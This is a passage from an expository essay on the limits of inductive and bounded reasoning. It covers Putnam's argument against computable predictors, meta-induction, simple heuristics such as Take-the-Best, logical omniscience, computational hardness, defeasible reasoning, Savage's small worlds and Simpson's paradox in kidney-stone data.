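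No one can compute these predictions. In a 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to construct, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence that defeats it. One such predictor is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next digit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1 if k of the first n digits were 1s.

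1. Before any digits, the rule gives 1 a probability of 1/2. Make the first digit 1.
2. The rule now gives 1 a probability of 2/3. Make the second digit 0.
3. After one 1 and one 0, the rule is back at 1/2. Make the third digit 1.
4. The rule now gives 1 a probability of 3/5. Make the fourth digit 0.

Continuing in this way produces a sequence that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The pattern is easy to predict, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct digit a probability above one half.

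The same construction works for every computable predictor. At each step, it runs the predictor on the digits so far and chooses a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. Because the predictor is a program, the construction is too, so the sequence is computable. The predictor loses at least one bit on every digit, while a second predictor that runs the construction loses nothing. Extending Laplace's rule to recognise alternating digits would improve it, but the new rule would still be a computable predictor, so the construction would produce a different sequence on which it does badly.

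Solomonoff's mixture succeeds on every computable sequence, so it cannot itself be computable. The obstacle is that no program can list exactly those programs that always deliver a prediction. Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's approach rigorous in the early 1970s by allowing programs that may stop producing digits. A program can list all of these, and one can approximate the resulting mixture ever more closely from below. But to predict a digit, the learner has to divide one approximated number by another. The quotient approaches the right value, but she can never tell how close it is, and a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one.

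A finite learner has to stop the approximation at some point and make her prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can decide when to stop, the learner's whole method is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide this, she cannot follow the method. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the predictions depend on which universal computer one uses to measure program length. In certain respects this choice makes no difference in the limit, but it can change the probability of any particular sequence by any factor. The paper concludes that the method is either subjective or useless as a guide to science.

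"Useless" seems too strong. The ideal guarantees that the learner's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's weight, which limits the harm from considering more hypotheses. But it offers less support for preferring simple hypotheses than its admirers suppose. Sterkenburg argues that the mixture succeeds because it gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class, and that its preference for short programs plays no part in the proof. The proof of the loss guarantee also works for a mixture of just ten computable methods, which a finite learner can use.

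### Learning which method to trust

Suppose a learner has N methods to choose from and does not know which is best. In each of T rounds, she sees what every method predicts, makes her own prediction, and then learns the outcome. One good strategy is to predict a weighted average, in which method i has a weight proportional to

exp(−η L<sub>i</sub>),

where L<sub>i</sub> is the total loss of method i so far and η is a number that controls how quickly she abandons unsuccessful methods. If she sets η to √(8 ln N / T), her average loss per round exceeds that of the best method by at most

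√(ln N / 2T).

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.034 and η is about 0.136. A method whose total loss is 20 higher than another's therefore has about one fifteenth of the other's weight. Consulting 1,000 methods instead of 10 would raise the bound only to 0.059.

The bound requires each loss to lie between 0 and 1 and the loss function to be convex, meaning that the loss from an averaged prediction never exceeds the average of the separate losses. The learner must also know T in advance and see how every method did in each round, including those she gave little weight. The bound holds wherever the outcomes come from, even if an adversary who knows her strategy chooses them.

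This is consistent with Putnam's argument. Suppose the adversary builds a sequence against her as Putnam describes, and her loss in each round is the difference between her probability for 1 and the actual digit. She then loses at least 0.5 in every round. After 1,000 rounds, the bound implies that even the best of her ten methods has lost at least 0.466 per round on average, which is hardly better than guessing, so only a method outside her ten could have predicted the sequence.

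The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses results of this kind to answer Hume. As *Identification and indetermination in the meta-inductive approach to induction* explains, Hans Reichenbach proposed in the 1930s to stop trying to show that induction is reliable and to argue instead that it is the best method available. Induction will find the pattern if nature is uniform, and he thought no other method would succeed if it is not. But he could not rule out that a clairvoyant would succeed where induction failed. Schurz's solution is to apply induction to the methods themselves. A learner who weights methods by their past success will start to follow a clairvoyant who has been predicting well.

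Schurz's argument has two steps. The first is a mathematical proof, which assumes nothing about nature, that weighting methods by past success is optimal in the long run among the methods available to the learner. The second is the observation that ordinary scientific induction has been the most successful method so far, so the learner should rely on it. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz (2023) adds that the first step holds for any set of weights on possible worlds, including the equal weights behind Wolpert's theorem.

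*The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* accepts much of this argument but finds that it establishes less than hoped. The second step needs a very strong premise about how successful science has been compared with its rivals. Even with that premise, the argument justifies following science only for now, because another method could later overtake it.

The guarantee is also weak when all the methods are poor. If the best of ten astrologers has an average loss of 0.45, the learner is guaranteed only that her average loss will be no higher than 0.484. The bound compares methods on the outcomes that occurred. If her predictions influence the outcomes, as the overconfident team member's decisions did, the bound does not account for the better outcomes that another method might have led to.

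### Why ignoring information can help

Since every method needs some inductive bias, one might expect the best methods to assume as little as possible. With limited data, the opposite is often true. Suppose the quantity to estimate is 20, and imagine applying a method to many different samples. Its statistical bias is the difference between its average estimate and 20, and its variance is how much the estimates scatter around their own average, measured by the mean squared distance. For predictions of new observations,

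expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is random variation that no method could predict. A flexible method whose estimates average 20 with a variance of 16 has an error of 16 plus noise. A rigid one whose estimates average 18 with a variance of 1 has an error of 4 + 1 = 5 plus noise, although it is wrong on average.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, show the effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 days. Higher-degree polynomials always fitted the sample better, but a polynomial of degree 4 best predicted the other days, and predictions became worse at higher degrees. In an artificial example where the true curve had degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true one. The degree-10 curve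 predicted worse because it mostly fitted noise.

Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein found something similar in 1999 when they tested Take-the-Best, the rule that chooses between two options using the most reliable clue that separates them. The test, described in *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008), used 20 datasets on subjects such as house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates. One task was to say which of two American cities had more homeless people per head, and the most reliable clue was whether a city had rent control. Los Angeles had it and Chicago did not, so Take-the-Best correctly picked Los Angeles. The same clue led it to wrongly pick New York over Chicago.

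The researchers trained each method on half the objects and tested it on the other half. They compared Take-the-Best with three other methods: multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each clue; a tally, which counts favourable clues equally; and Minimalist, which looks at clues in random order.

| Method | Clues used on average | Correct on training data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
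| Take-the-Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the data it had seen best, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while Take-the-Best's fell by four. Regression has to estimate a weight for every clue and is sensitive to correlations between clues, so in a small sample it fits many chance patterns. Take-the-Best ignores the correlations. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that its advantage comes from lower variance and does not depend on the world being simple.

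A rule is "ecologically rational" if it suits the environment in which someone uses it. Take-the-Best suits an environment in which each clue outweighs all the less important ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The later clues can then never outweigh the first one that separates the options, so a linear model with those weights gives the same answers. Four of the 20 datasets had this structure. Where there are many useful clues, a simple tally can do better, because the clues can offset one another's errors. Even in an environment with a suitable structure, Take-the-Best may not be the most accurate rule. In one artificial example, it had no statistical bias but was still less accurate than a version that took account of correlations between clues, because Take-the-Best had higher variance.

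Take-the-Best compares less favorably with some methods other than regression. Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey tested it on the same 20 problems against a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how the clues depend on one another. The network predicted better, by up to three percentage points on average, but needed days of computing time. The comparison with regression also used homelessness data in which five numerical clues had been converted into yes-or-no ones, which removed information that regression could have used.

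In 2003, Nick Chater and his colleagues compared a simple rule, Take-the-Best, with a neural network and other complex methods on the task of judging which of two German cities is larger. Take-the-Best did at least as well as its rivals when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, but worse with larger samples. Henry Brighton later pointed out that they had tested the methods partly on the cities used for training, which favours methods that memorise accidental patterns in the training data. When he tested them only on new cities, Take-the-Best outperformed its rivals at every sample size. This answers the objection that the rule does worse with larger samples on that task, but a different environment could still reverse the result. The findings also give no reason to abandon statistics as a standard for judging heuristics, since statistics explains why the simple rule does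 better.

Someone who wants to use Take-the-Best therefore has to recognise when it is suitable. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked people to play bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six clues. Participants began receiving feedback after the first 24 pairs. For one group, Take-the-Best gave the correct answer about 90% of the time, and their choices came to agree with it more often. For the other group, a rule that weighed all the clues was correct about as often, and their choices moved away from Take-the-Best. Both groups learned from experience which method to use, but this would help them judge new companies only if those companies resembled the ones they had already seen.

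## What limits of time, memory and computation add

Take-the-Best can predict better than methods that use more information, but other shortcuts reduce accuracy, and people use them because the full calculation would take too long. As a result, a reasoner with limited time and memory can be wrong even about something that her information already settles. The driver with the stuck fuel gauge, by contrast, lacked evidence, and the coin tosser's hypotheses left out the truth.

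### Betting on a digit of pi

A bookmaker sells tickets that pay £1 if the digit in the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal place of pi is 7. The definition of pi determines the digit, but Mira has no practical way to work it out. She gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1 and will pay up to 10p for a ticket.

This seems sensible, and her credences add up to 1, but they are incoherent by the usual standard, which requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. Theorists normally extend this requirement to mathematics. If the digit is 7, it is 7 in every possible situation, so Mira ought to be certain of it. A coherent reasoner therefore has to be logically omniscient, meaning that she knows everything that follows from what she accepts. As Declan Smithies explains in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, she must also be equally confident of logically equivalent claims, and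 at least as confident of a claim's consequences as of the claim itself.

In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory. He added that this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

Joyce's theorem doesn't help Mira either. Her Brier score is 0.90 whichever digit is correct, and certainty in the correct digit would score a perfect 0. So she knows better credences exist, but she would have to compute the digit to find them. Among the options available to her, spreading her credence evenly is much better than picking a digit at random and being certain of it, which would score 1.8 on average. This assumes that nobody can predict remote digits of pi without computing them, which seems true but nobody has proved.

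Savage suspected that a theory that accounted for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox, though he could not show it. I. J. Good's 1983 proposal would have Mira imagine an accomplice who knows the digit, and be uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The encyclopedia objects that this changes what she is uncertain about. Another proposal counts a claim as possible until the reasoner has found it inconsistent with her information. All ten digits are then possible for Mira, and her credences are coherent after all. But what counts as coherent for her can then change as she thinks, without any new observation.

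More computing power would not remove every difficulty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a program that chooses between a sure payment of 0.5 and a second option, which pays 1 if the program is one that takes the sure payment in this situation and 0 otherwise. If the program knew every logical truth, it would know its own choice in advance. But if it knew that it would take the sure payment, the second option would be better because it would pay 1. If it knew that it would take the second option, the sure payment would be better because the second option would pay 0. So no program can both know every logical truth and always choose the better option.

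### Checking beliefs for consistency

Nobody can fully check their beliefs for consistency either, though this seems a more modest requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about a person with 140 logically independent beliefs. Each belief could be true or false, so there are 2<sup>140</sup>, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup>, combinations of truth values to check. The article mistakenly calls these pairs of beliefs, but there are only 9,730 pairs (140 × 139 / 2), which would take under three hours to check at one pair a second.

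Checking pairs is not enough, though, because three beliefs can conflict even if any two of them are compatible. For example, someone might believe that Tom or Sue took the keys, that Tom did not take them, and that Sue did not take them. Independent beliefs cannot conflict by themselves, but people also have beliefs that connect them, such as that if one is true, another is false. The most direct way to rule out every conflict is to search for a combination of truth values that makes all the beliefs true together. According to the encyclopedia, a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years for this search. That estimate assumes about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> combinations a second, and one more independent belief would double the time.

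Cleverer methods are often much faster, but nobody has found one that is fast for every set of beliefs. Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which someone can quickly check a proof of "yes". For example, a combination of truth values that makes all the beliefs true proves that they are consistent. Checking consistency is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

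### Why Bayesian calculation is hard

The taxi-cab problem needs only a few lines of arithmetic because it has two hypotheses and one piece of evidence. A doctor who considers 30 diseases and symptoms, each present or absent, faces more than a billion combinations. A Bayesian network reduces the amount to store by recording only which variables directly affect which others, but the doctor still has to calculate the probability of a disease from the symptoms. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this calculation is NP-hard in general. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is also NP-hard to approximate the probability with a guaranteed error below 0.5, a limit anyone can meet exactly by always answering 0.5.

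These results are about networks in general, but many particular networks are easy to solve. A fast exact method exists if no two variables are connected by more than one path, or if the network divides into small overlapping groups. If the observed symptoms are not too rare, the doctor can also simulate many patients and count how many of those with the symptoms have the disease.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, finds that the difficulty remains even in very small decisions. Suppose a regulator has to approve or reject a drug that is either safe or dangerous. She has no table of how probable each test result is for each kind of drug, but she knows exactly how the laboratory produces the result, which Liu represents as a program she can read and run. If neither action is best for both kinds of drug, and a standard conjecture holds, no fast method always finds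 the better action, even when the test has only two possible results. The proof builds a hard counting problem into the program, so that its answer determines whether the regulator's posterior falls just above or just below the point where the better action changes.

Accepting a slightly worse decision does little to make the computation easier. Suppose the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.5. A regulator who ignores the test and approves everything always gets at least half of the best available value. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee more than half for every possible test result.

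The regulator can do better if she needs good decisions only on average and the test has few possible results. She can run the program many times for each kind of drug and base her decisions on the frequencies she sees. If the two kinds are equally probable and there are ten possible results, Liu's formula implies that about 1,900 runs for each kind give her at least a 95% chance of reaching 90% of the best average value. For a thousand possible results, the figure is about 124,000. But a result made up of 100 yes-or-no readings has 2<sup>100</sup> possible values, and the method would then take far more runs than she could carry out.

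These theorems all concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every test, much as the arguments in the previous section ruled out a learner that works in every environment. Liu stresses that particular tests may still be easy to interpret, and a real laboratory's results are unlikely to encode a counting problem.

### Errors from stopping early

A reasoner who cannot finish a calculation has to stop somewhere. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. Up to 10, exactly half do: 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 (which is 2 × 2 × 2). The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257. Someone who checked one value of n every second would take nearly 29 years to reach that number.

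A conjecture about whole numbers can hold for the first million cases and still be false. A mathematician who had checked only those cases would have good inductive evidence for a false belief. The rules of arithmetic would give her every premise she needed to refute it, but she would not have had time to apply them far enough.

People also stop thinking about a question before they have gone through everything they know. In an example from David Thorstad's *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Loeb is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he recalls, such as that Mainz is a state capital, all suggest that Mainz is larger, so he stops and concludes that it is. Unluckily, his evidence as a whole supports Lübeck. Stopping is reasonable because he has no sign that his sample is biased and the question does not matter much. Yet his belief is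 irrational on the traditional view that a rational belief must fit the believer's total evidence.

Thorstad also describes the opposite case. Gertrude, a store's head of security, has 17 hours of video of a suspected shoplifter. The first hour convinces her, with good reason, but she watches the other 16 anyway. Her inquiry wastes time, although her belief fits the evidence. Some theorists, following Simon, judge a belief by whether the inquiry that produced it was rational, which makes Loeb's belief rational and Gertrude's irrational. Thorstad prefers to judge the two separately, so that Loeb inquired rationally but has an irrational belief. This keeps the traditional rule for beliefs. It also shows that the question of whether someone handled the available evidence well is ambiguous, since Loeb could have recalled the facts about Lübeck but had not.

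The errors from stopping early can also consistently lean in one direction. In what psychologists call anchoring, a person's estimate stays too close to the number they started from. Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and their colleagues explain anchoring as "resource-rational", meaning that it makes good use of limited time and effort. On their account, people start from the anchor and adjust in steps, each of which tends to improve the estimate less than the last, until the next step is no longer worth the time and effort.

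For example, suppose a buyer estimates a car's value by adjusting from an asking price that is £6,400 too high. Each adjustment halves her error but takes effort she values at £500. The first three adjustments reduce the error by £3,200, £1,600 and £800. The fourth would reduce it by only £400, so she stops with her estimate still £800 too high. If the asking price had been £6,400 too low, she would have ended up £800 too low. Averaging the estimates of many such buyers would not remove the error, because they all started from the same price.

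On this account, anchoring should weaken when the cost of thinking falls. If each adjustment cost the buyer only £150, she would make five and end up £200 from the right value. But Liu notes that researchers using models of this sort generally assume the limitation and work out the behaviour from it. Unless someone measures the cost of thinking independently, a researcher can make almost any bias look efficient by choosing a suitable cost.

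### Standards for a reasoner with limits

Simon proposed satisficing, in which the reasoner sets an aspiration level and stops at the first option that reaches it, as a homeowner might accept the first offer above £300,000. If the search ends, the chosen option is good enough by the reasoner's own standard, but the search may never end and the level may not be sensible. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, grant that Simon's work describes real behaviour well but object that it offers no general way to decide how a reasoner should be built.

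In 1971 I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. The trouble is that choosing the best deliberation also takes computation, and this choice is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a range of environments **E** if it is

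l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax V(l, M, **E**),

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in those environments. The time a program spends thinking counts against it automatically, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

In one of their examples, a machine can choose an action using any of three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A procedure that has not finished by the deadline receives no reward. The table gives the expected reward of running each procedure alone under three kinds of deadline.

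| Procedure | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 10 seconds | Deadline at a random time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, reward 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds, reward 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds, reward 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The most accurate procedure is the best choice only if the machine is sure to have time for it. A bounded-optimal program achieves the highest expected reward possible on its machine, starting from the first decision. But it is optimal only relative to the probabilities the designer assigned to environments and deadlines, and because expected reward is an average, any single answer may be wrong. Finding such a program can also be very hard, though Russell and Subramanian show how to do it for a simple class of machines.

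In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad (2023) proposes norms for inquiry instead of an optimal design. One norm is that using up something valuable, such as time or attention, is a reason against pursuing an inquiry. Another is that a shortcut must suit its environment, as Take-the-Best must. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Thorstad holds that purely epistemic norms apply to beliefs but not to inquiry, which should be judged by everything that matters in the situation. Someone who follows these norms can claim to have used her resources well, judged over many similar problems. Loeb could claim that too, so following the norms does not guarantee that a particular belief is true.

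Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, keeps rationality more closely connected to truth by adapting reliabilism to limited reasoners. He imagines a theorem that is far too hard for him to prove but that SuperMind proves without effort. SuperMind should believe the theorem and Hughes should suspend judgement, because only SuperMind can reliably get it right. Similarly, if complicated evidence makes the probability of rain in Paris exactly 0.67745, SuperMind should believe that, while Hughes should believe only that the probability is between 0.5 and 0.8. By this standard, Mira should have no belief about which digit comes up, although Hughes discusses beliefs, not credences. Whether rationality guarantees truth depends on how reliable a method has to be, which Hughes leaves open. Unless the method must never be wrong, some rational beliefs will be false, like Rob's.

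Two further standards concern how a reasoner learns about questions whose answers she cannot compute in time. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues call theirs logical induction. It treats credences in mathematical claims as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A computer program can satisfy this requirement, and its credences become coherent in the limit. If no efficient method can predict the remote digits of pi, the program also learns to give each possible value of a remote digit a credence of about 0.1.

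Oesterheld and colleagues, partly inspired by that work, set a standard for decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices and considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its own estimates of its rewards must not be too high on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

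Suppose that in each round the agent can take a known sum between 0 and 1 or bet on a remote binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly that sum. The agent always receives the promised sum when it follows this hypothesis, so it can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bets pay more on average than promised, and the agent has to accept this hypothesis too. Eventually the agent bets when the known sum is below 0.5 and takes the sum when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In the same way, it learns to take the sure payment in the puzzle about the program that knows its own choice.

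A computer can run such an agent, for example by letting the hypotheses bid against one another for control of each decision. But the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, which recalls Putnam's argument against computable predictors. The guarantees also hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agent need not bet sensibly on pi at the start, and that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on a particular unproved conjecture. Bounded optimality's guarantee applies immediately, but it requires the designer to supply the probabilities. These learning standards avoid that requirement without limiting how long the agent may take to learn.

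### Whether limits change the standard

Some philosophers think none of these proposals replaces the original standard. Jennifer Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, argues that ideal norms such as full coherence apply to actual human beings, who fail to meet them. One might object that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but Carr replies that this principle is doubtful for beliefs. Some patients have a delusion that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else, and no proof will change their minds. They are irrational even though, in a sense, they cannot believe otherwise. If we apply Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses, Mira's limits would excuse her incoherence without making it rational.

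Carr does not dismiss the more lenient, ordinary judgements of rationality. Carr thinks they share one ranking of better and worse beliefs with ideal judgements, but differ in which facts about the believer they hold fixed. Similarly, suppose Kerry's library books are due at six, and at twenty to six she is an hour away. It is true that she ought to return them by six, and also true that, given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Ordinary judgements of rationality then depend on which facts we hold fixed, and no choice is uniquely correct. Holding fixed Mira's brain, her education or the ten minutes she has left would each give a different standard.

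Thorstad answers that a theory of bounded rationality need not rest on convention, because it could require people to think in whatever way makes their beliefs most accurate. He also leans towards the stronger view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it depends on the reasoner's limits. We don't need a second kind of rational action for people who can lift five-ton boulders, so he sees no need for a second kind of rational thought for reasoners without cognitive limits. He remarks in *Inquiry under bounds* that, on the standard picture, the same requirements apply to toddlers and toads.

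The ideal standard, unlike the others, would rule out false beliefs about logic. Smithies holds that rationality requires people to be infallible about logic, though not about the observable world. A demon who gave someone false experiences of a park could leave her rationality intact, but one who made contradictions seem true to her would damage it. Richard Foley objected that if knowing all of logic is an ideal, so is knowing all the facts, and nobody calls a person irrational for missing some of those. Smithies thinks the two demons show a difference between logic and observation. If he is right, an ideally rational person could be wrong about her fuel tank but never about logic. Nor could she be wrong about a digit of pi if the view extends to mathematics, as he believes it does. This guarantee exists only because the standard itself demands the right answer, and no finite reasoner can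 meet that demand for every question.

It is also unclear how much a finite reasoner gains by getting closer to the ideal. Carr concedes that getting closer is not always an improvement. Dantas (2023), in *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal*, compared two simulated explorers of a cave with hidden pits. One was fully Bayesian, and the other followed simpler rules and could withhold belief. In one of the conditions tested, the second explorer scored better on Dantas's preferred measure of true belief. This evidence is limited because the measure rewards agents for committing themselves to less. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues more generally that philosophers need to check that results about ideal reasoners also hold in other settings before relying on them.

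## How omitted context can overturn a well-reasoned conclusion

Every finite reasoner has an incomplete picture of the situation, and one missing fact may be enough to overturn a conclusion reached without any mistake. Ben could not have discovered that his fuel gauge had stuck just by using more computing power, although Mira could find her digit of pi that way.

### Conclusions that new facts can cancel

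Ben concluded that he could reach the next town because his fuel gauge read half full. If a mechanic tells him the needle is stuck, he should drop that conclusion, even though it was reasonable to draw. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as reasoning whose argument is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid".

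In deduction, by contrast, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added, because the old proof is still a proof. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, explains it in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*. Someone who insists on deduction can change her mind only by giving up a premise, such as that the gauge is accurate, and her support for that premise was already defeasible.

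The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which a new fact can defeat a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a dipstick that came out almost dry when Ben pushed it into the tank. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. The mechanic's report is undercutting, because a stuck needle can point to half full however much petrol is in the tank. The report would leave Ben with no idea how much he had.

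Defeaters can also be defeated. If Ben learned that the mechanic had inspected the wrong car, his original conclusion would be reasonable again. On Pollock's theory, a belief is warranted if some argument for it survives every counter-argument that the person's evidence provides. Facts outside that evidence do not affect whether the belief is warranted. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock describes the long-held philosophical view that good reasoning must be deductively valid as thoroughly discredited, because it would leave us with no justified beliefs even about the colour of a wall in front of us.

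### Exceptions that nobody can list

Ben might try to protect himself by adding the exceptions to his rule. A gauge at half full means half a tank of petrol unless the needle has stuck, or a wire has corroded, or somebody has put water in the tank. McCarthy ran into the same difficulty when he tried to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, and he called it the qualification problem. However many conditions a programmer adds to a rule, someone can always think of another. To cross a river in a rowing boat, for example, a person needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other.

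People can reason without listing everything that might interfere. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. People don't usually suggest walking to a bridge or worry that the boat leaks, although the puzzle rules out neither. To capture this habit, McCarthy proposed a rule called circumscription, under which a reasoner assumes that a situation contains no more oddities than her information requires.

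We can safely presume that nothing unmentioned matters in a puzzle, because its writer was supposed to include everything relevant, but we have no such assurance about a real river. According to the encyclopedia, we nevertheless treat the situation as a "closed world" whenever we make a prediction, assuming that nothing we left out will intrude in time to change the result. We also presume that a factor is irrelevant until we learn otherwise, because new factors turn up constantly and we could not test them all in advance. Some exceptions have not yet come up, and we may not be able to imagine them.

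### Small worlds

Leonard Savage, who raised the problem of betting on pi, restricted his own theory of decision for a related reason. To apply the theory, a person must list her possible actions, the possible states of the world, and the consequence of each action in each state. Savage said the theory was suitable only for "small worlds". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term using two proverbs he used himself, saying that you can always look before you leap in a small world, but that a large world has bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives an example of each. A manufacturer looking for the can design that uses the least tin can be sure of having found it, but an aircraft maker has to design a flight control system for conditions too complex to specify fully.

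In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) writes that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world. Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another. He expected her to achieve this by imagining everything she might later learn, comparing what she would believe in each case, and adjusting her opinions until they were consistent. She can do this only if she can foresee everything she might learn. Binmore thinks that Newton, for example, could not reasonably have been expected to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

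Binmore compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who use Euclid's geometry on a round Earth. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as anyone can measure. But a triangle that joins the North Pole to two points a quarter of the way around the equator from each other has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. Euclid's proof contains no error, but it applies only to flat surfaces.

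A decision can go wrong in the same way. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, imagine a conservationist who wants to eradicate the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep paying people to pull it up by hand. Suppose she values eradication at 10, a wasted release at −2 and continued hand-pulling at 0, and has a credence of 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus. The expected value of releasing the moth is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8, so she should release it.

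She has not considered that the moth might also eat native plants. If she had, and had given this a credence of 0.1 and a value of −100, the expected value would have dropped by 10 to −1.2, and she should have kept the moth in its box. Both calculations are correct. The example is based on a real episode in which Australians released such a moth in the 1920s. It did eradicate the cactus, although some other animals they introduced to control pests turned out badly.

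### Two treatments for kidney stones

An omitted fact can reverse a conclusion even when the data are accurate and the arithmetic is simple. Julious and Mullee's *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (1994) presents the standard example, taken from a 1986 medical study, which compares two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A is open surgery, and treatment B removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. USC Dornsife's *Simpson's paradox* (2023) gives the success rates.

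| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better with small stones and with large ones, but a doctor who saw only the bottom row would reasonably prefer B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the patients who received A had large stones, compared with 23% of those who received B. According to USC Dornsife, nobody knew that stone size mattered until its effects were included.

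We can compare the treatments fairly by working out how each would have done with the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With that mix, A would have succeeded in 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3% of cases, and B in 77.9%. If stone size is the only relevant difference between the groups, A is the better choice even for a patient who does not yet know the size of her stone.

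Dividing patients into groups sometimes gives the worse comparison. Suppose the same numbers came from a randomized trial of two drugs that prevent strokes. The top row now contains patients who had low blood pressure a month after starting treatment, and the second row contains those who had high blood pressure. Drug B brought 270 of its 350 patients into the low group, compared with 87 for A. A has the higher success rate in both rows, but B lowers blood pressure in more patients, which moves them into the row where both drugs succeed more often. Comparing within rows ignores that benefit. The overall figures include it, so they are the right ones to use here, and B is the better drug.

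The two stories have the same numbers but differ in what causes what. The size of a stone affected which treatment the patient received, whereas the drug affected the patient's blood pressure. No statistical test on the table can distinguish these cases, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl has long stressed, so the doctor has to know how the numbers came about.

Dividing the patients by stone size may not be enough either. Suppose some of the small stones were easy for the surgeon to reach and others were hard.

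| Small stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reach | 78 of 80 (98%) | 149 of 150 (99%) |
| Hard to reach | 3 of 7 (43%) | 85 of 120 (71%) |
| All | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |

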